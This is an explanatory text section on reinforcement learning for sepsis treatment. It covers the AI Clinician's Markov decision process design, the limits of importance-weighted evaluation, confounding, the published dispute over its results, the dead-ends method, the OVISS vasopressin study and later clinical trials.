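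Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors first give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight through a drip, or 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram patient. If the average blood pressure stays below about 65 millimetres of mercury, they add a vasopressor, a drug that raises the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

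Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can starve tissues of blood. Doctors disagree about the right balance. They adjust both doses every few hours but may not learn for weeks whether the patient survives.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, turned this into a Markov decision process.

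| Part of the problem | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Development data | 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, 80% of them for training |
| Test data | 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States |
| Time step | 4 hours, for up to 72 hours per patient |
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results |
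| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Reward | 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and nothing in between |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per step |

The program counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, then solved the Bellman equation for the resulting table. It ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so it could recommend only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

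The table is large for the amount of data. The training records contain roughly 200,000 steps, or about 10 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Distinguishing 20% mortality from 15% takes about 460 patients on each treatment, by the formula from the key-and-door task. Dropping rare treatments and sharing information between states both help, but many recommendations must still rest on little evidence.

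On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and following the AI Clinician's advice would have raised this to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the advice, and it rose as doses went further above or below the recommended amounts.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%. They note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to lower mortality, so an improvement this large is a reason to check how they measured it.

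### Why an untried policy is hard to judge

The simplest way to test a new treatment policy on existing records is to find patients whose doctors happened to follow it and see how many survived. But if doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, only about one record in a million (2²⁰) matches the policy for 20 steps.

Importance weighting tries to make up for this by counting the matching records more heavily. The probability of a patient's record is a product of two kinds of terms: the chance that the doctor picks each treatment, and the chance that the patient responds as recorded. A new policy changes only the first kind. In the ratio between the two policies, the patient's responses therefore cancel, which leaves

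weight = product over all steps of [π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)].

The value of the new policy is then a weighted average over all patients:

estimated value = Σ (weight × return) / Σ weight.

This method is attractive because it needs no model of how patients respond. But a record that matches the policy for 20 steps gets a weight of about a million, because it represents all the patients whose doctors departed from the policy at some step.

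A single departure from the AI policy's recommendations would normally reduce a record's weight to zero. To use more of the records, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and takes another action 1% of the time.

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability and every patient stays for 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data. Each departure then divides the weight by 99. The table applies this to 3,417 patients, the number the researchers set aside in Boston to choose and check their model.

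| Departures from the advice | Expected patients | Relative weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 9,801 |
| 1 | 3 | 99 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 76 | 0.01 |
| 4 or more | 3,319 | 0.0001 or less |

Usually no patient matches completely, and the three patients with one departure then carry about 94% of the weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of this concentration, is (Σ weight)²/Σ weight², or about 3.4 in this case. If one patient did match completely, that patient would carry 97% of the weight.

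About 19% of the Boston patients died within 90 days. Three patients picked at random would therefore all survive 53% of the time, which would make even a policy that had no effect look almost perfect. The usual way to estimate uncertainty, redrawing patients from the same records many times, wouldn't reveal this problem, because redrawing from three survivors mostly produces survivors.

The researchers also built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen version on the second database was a safeguard against this. But a larger database solves only part of the problem, because even with 79,073 patients, under the same assumptions, only about five would match for all 14 steps.

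### Sicker patients get more drug

Adding more records doesn't correct for information the records leave out. Suppose 2,000 patients have the same recorded measurements, but half of them look much worse to the doctor at the bedside. The doctor gives a drug to most of the patients who look worse and to few of the others.

| | Looks worse | Looks better | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
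| Mortality with the drug | 40% | 8% | 36.8% |
| Patients not given the drug | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Mortality without the drug | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, but in the combined records it appears to more than double mortality. This is confounding, because the patient's condition affects both the treatment and the outcome. Importance weighting doesn't help, since half of the patients in this recorded state got the drug, so every patient in it gets the same weight. The hidden light in Zhang's two-button example caused the same problem.

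Confounding also weakens the finding that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the advice. Patients who get no vasopressor are usually the least ill, so even if a program always advised no vasopressor, mortality would be low among the patients whose treatment matched its advice.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, published guidelines for this kind of research in 2019. They told readers to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients effectively supported the estimate, and whether the program would behave as intended with future patients.

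### A dispute over giving no drugs

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues had also estimated the value of never giving any fluid or vasopressor in the original paper. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the odd result that, in most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than what the doctors had done.

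In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the estimate for giving no drugs relies only on patients who got none, and that those patients were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

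The second point is reasonable, since a program that copied the treatment of healthy patients would recommend fewer drugs. But the reply concedes that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. The AI policy's different doses don't rule out other biases in its score.

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient they plotted, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below 65. Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one chosen patient proves little.

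The criticism of the 4-hour steps is harder to dismiss. A patient's blood pressure can crash and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within four hours. The average for that period may look normal, so the program could learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* later found in a simulated trial that policies trained on fixed time steps adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. The standard evaluation doesn't reveal this problem if it uses records cut into the same steps.

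To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the data, so the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' care. But the comparison doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments the doctors seldom chose, which a different policy depends on.

The two sides disagreed less about using the program. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients and needed to be tested on new patients.

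### Blood pressure as a reward

Jeter and colleagues also objected to rewarding only survival. Vasopressors act on blood pressure almost at once, so a program rewarded for normal pressure would learn within minutes whether a dose had worked. This reward would also reduce the credit assignment problem, since a patient may receive a dozen or more doses before the single survival-based reward of 100 or −100.

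Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve such signs and still lower the chance of survival. One of their examples is a 2000 trial of mechanical ventilation. Patients who got smaller breaths had worse oxygen levels in the first days, but 31% died, compared with 40% of those who got larger breaths. A program rewarded for oxygen levels would have chosen the larger breaths. Gottesman and colleagues warned that a reward for blood pressure alone could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors.

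The same applies to lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A falling level usually accompanies recovery, but a treatment that lowers lactate doesn't necessarily save the patient. As with the boat race, a program rewarded for lowering lactate would maximise that reward even if doing so didn't help the patient.

### Learning which treatments to avoid

In 2021, Mehdi Fatemi, Taylor Killian and colleagues proposed medical dead-ends, a method with the more modest goal of identifying treatments to avoid rather than the best one.

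A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, like a Sokoban level with a box stuck in a corner. A rescue state is one from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. The researchers' safety rule is that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the less often a policy should choose it. If a treatment leads to a dead-end 30% of the time, the policy should choose it at most 70% of the time, and it should never choose a treatment that always leads to one.

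To apply the rule, one doesn't need a list of dead-ends. The program learns values for a problem in which death gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discounting. Q_D(s, a) is then minus the probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care afterwards. In a dead-end, it is −1 for every treatment. A treatment that leads to a dead-end 30% of the time has a Q_D of −0.3 or lower, so the policy obeys the rule if

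π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

A second network learns the opposite problem, with a reward of 1 for survival. The program raises a flag only when both networks indicate danger.

Fatemi and colleagues tried this on records of about 19,300 sepsis admissions from the same Boston hospital. Between 20% and 40% of the patients who died had at least one flag, many of them 48 hours or more before death.

Records often contain too few examples of the alternatives to show which treatment is best, but enough examples of one treatment to show that death often follows it. Avoiding dangerous treatments is therefore a more realistic goal than finding the best one. But the method is still open to confounding. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look as if they are dying, the drug will appear to lead to dead-ends. And no record can prove that a state is a real dead-end, because a treatment that nobody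 tried might have saved the patient.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. The model made one yes-or-no choice each hour for up to 120 hours, instead of choosing among 25 actions as the AI Clinician did. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure.

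The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 others.

| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died. Applying the odds ratio to that rate would give a mortality of about 36%.

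Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many recorded differences between patients and tested how fragile the result was. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were 1.46 times as common among patients treated according to the rule and affected survival by a similar ratio. Attentive care might be such a factor, as the researchers mention, because a team that watches its patients closely may start vasopressin early and also do many other things well.

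The result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant with 2-hour steps, with equal weights for every part of the reward, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The lower discount factor raised the odds ratio to 0.91. At 0.95 per hour, an outcome 120 hours away keeps 0.2% of its weight, compared with 30% at 0.99, so the program would have learned mostly from the short-term signs.

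Nobody in this study used the rule to treat a patient. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Randomised trials of vasopressin had already found no significant effect on mortality, as The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that using vasopressin earlier does not lower mortality in septic shock. A rule that picks the right moment for each patient could still do better than an early start for everyone, but the 2026 finding makes the benefit suggested by OVISS less likely.

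### Tests with doctors and patients

The AI Clinician's developers first tested it in "shadow mode", showing its advice on patients' data to off-duty clinicians. A second study was to run it on bedside computers in four British intensive-care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. The study's registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists a planned enrolment of 64. The study was observational, with no randomised comparison, so it could not have settled whether the advice saves lives.

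Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, ran a randomised experiment with doctors. Their program finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. When evaluated by importance weighting on 6,928 patients, it did better than the doctors overall. But its advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely.

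The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians in the United States descriptions of up to six such difficult cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician got one of three kinds of advice, and decided one case without advice.

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
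| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice, although physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of treatments to avoid. Physicians who got a poor recommendation often changed it slightly into a better one. The weak result for lists of treatments to avoid is discouraging for the dead-ends approach, at least as a way of presenting advice, and some physicians said they would rather hear what to do. But this program used a simpler method than Fatemi's to choose its warnings, and the experiment measured agreement with experts, not survival.

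Other trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice without using the program. In the CLOVERS trial of 1,563 patients, Shapiro and colleagues compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The ARISE FLUIDS trial, reviewed by Morgenstern (2026), made a similar comparison in emergency departments. According to the registration listed by DataLookout, the trial was to enroll 1,000 participants and give them the assigned treatment for 6 to 24 hours. The two groups spent the same number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90 (difference 0.0, confidence interval −2.7 to 2.7). Fluid in the lungs occurred in 0.6% of patients given less fluid and 5.0% of those given more. These trials show that the average patient gains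 little or no survival from the shift the AI Clinician recommended, but not whether tailoring the doses to each patient would help.

In a 2026 randomised trial, a language-model system gave doctors feedback on their sepsis care but did not recommend doses. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the system affected how well doctors followed a US treatment standard but had no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or 30-day mortality.

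No prospective or randomised test has yet shown that reinforcement-learning advice on fluids or vasopressors improves survival. Randomisation would remove the confounding, because chance rather than the patient's condition would decide who gets the advice. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group. The Cleveland Clinic's pilot trial of early against standard vasopressin, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, plans to enrol 300 in total.
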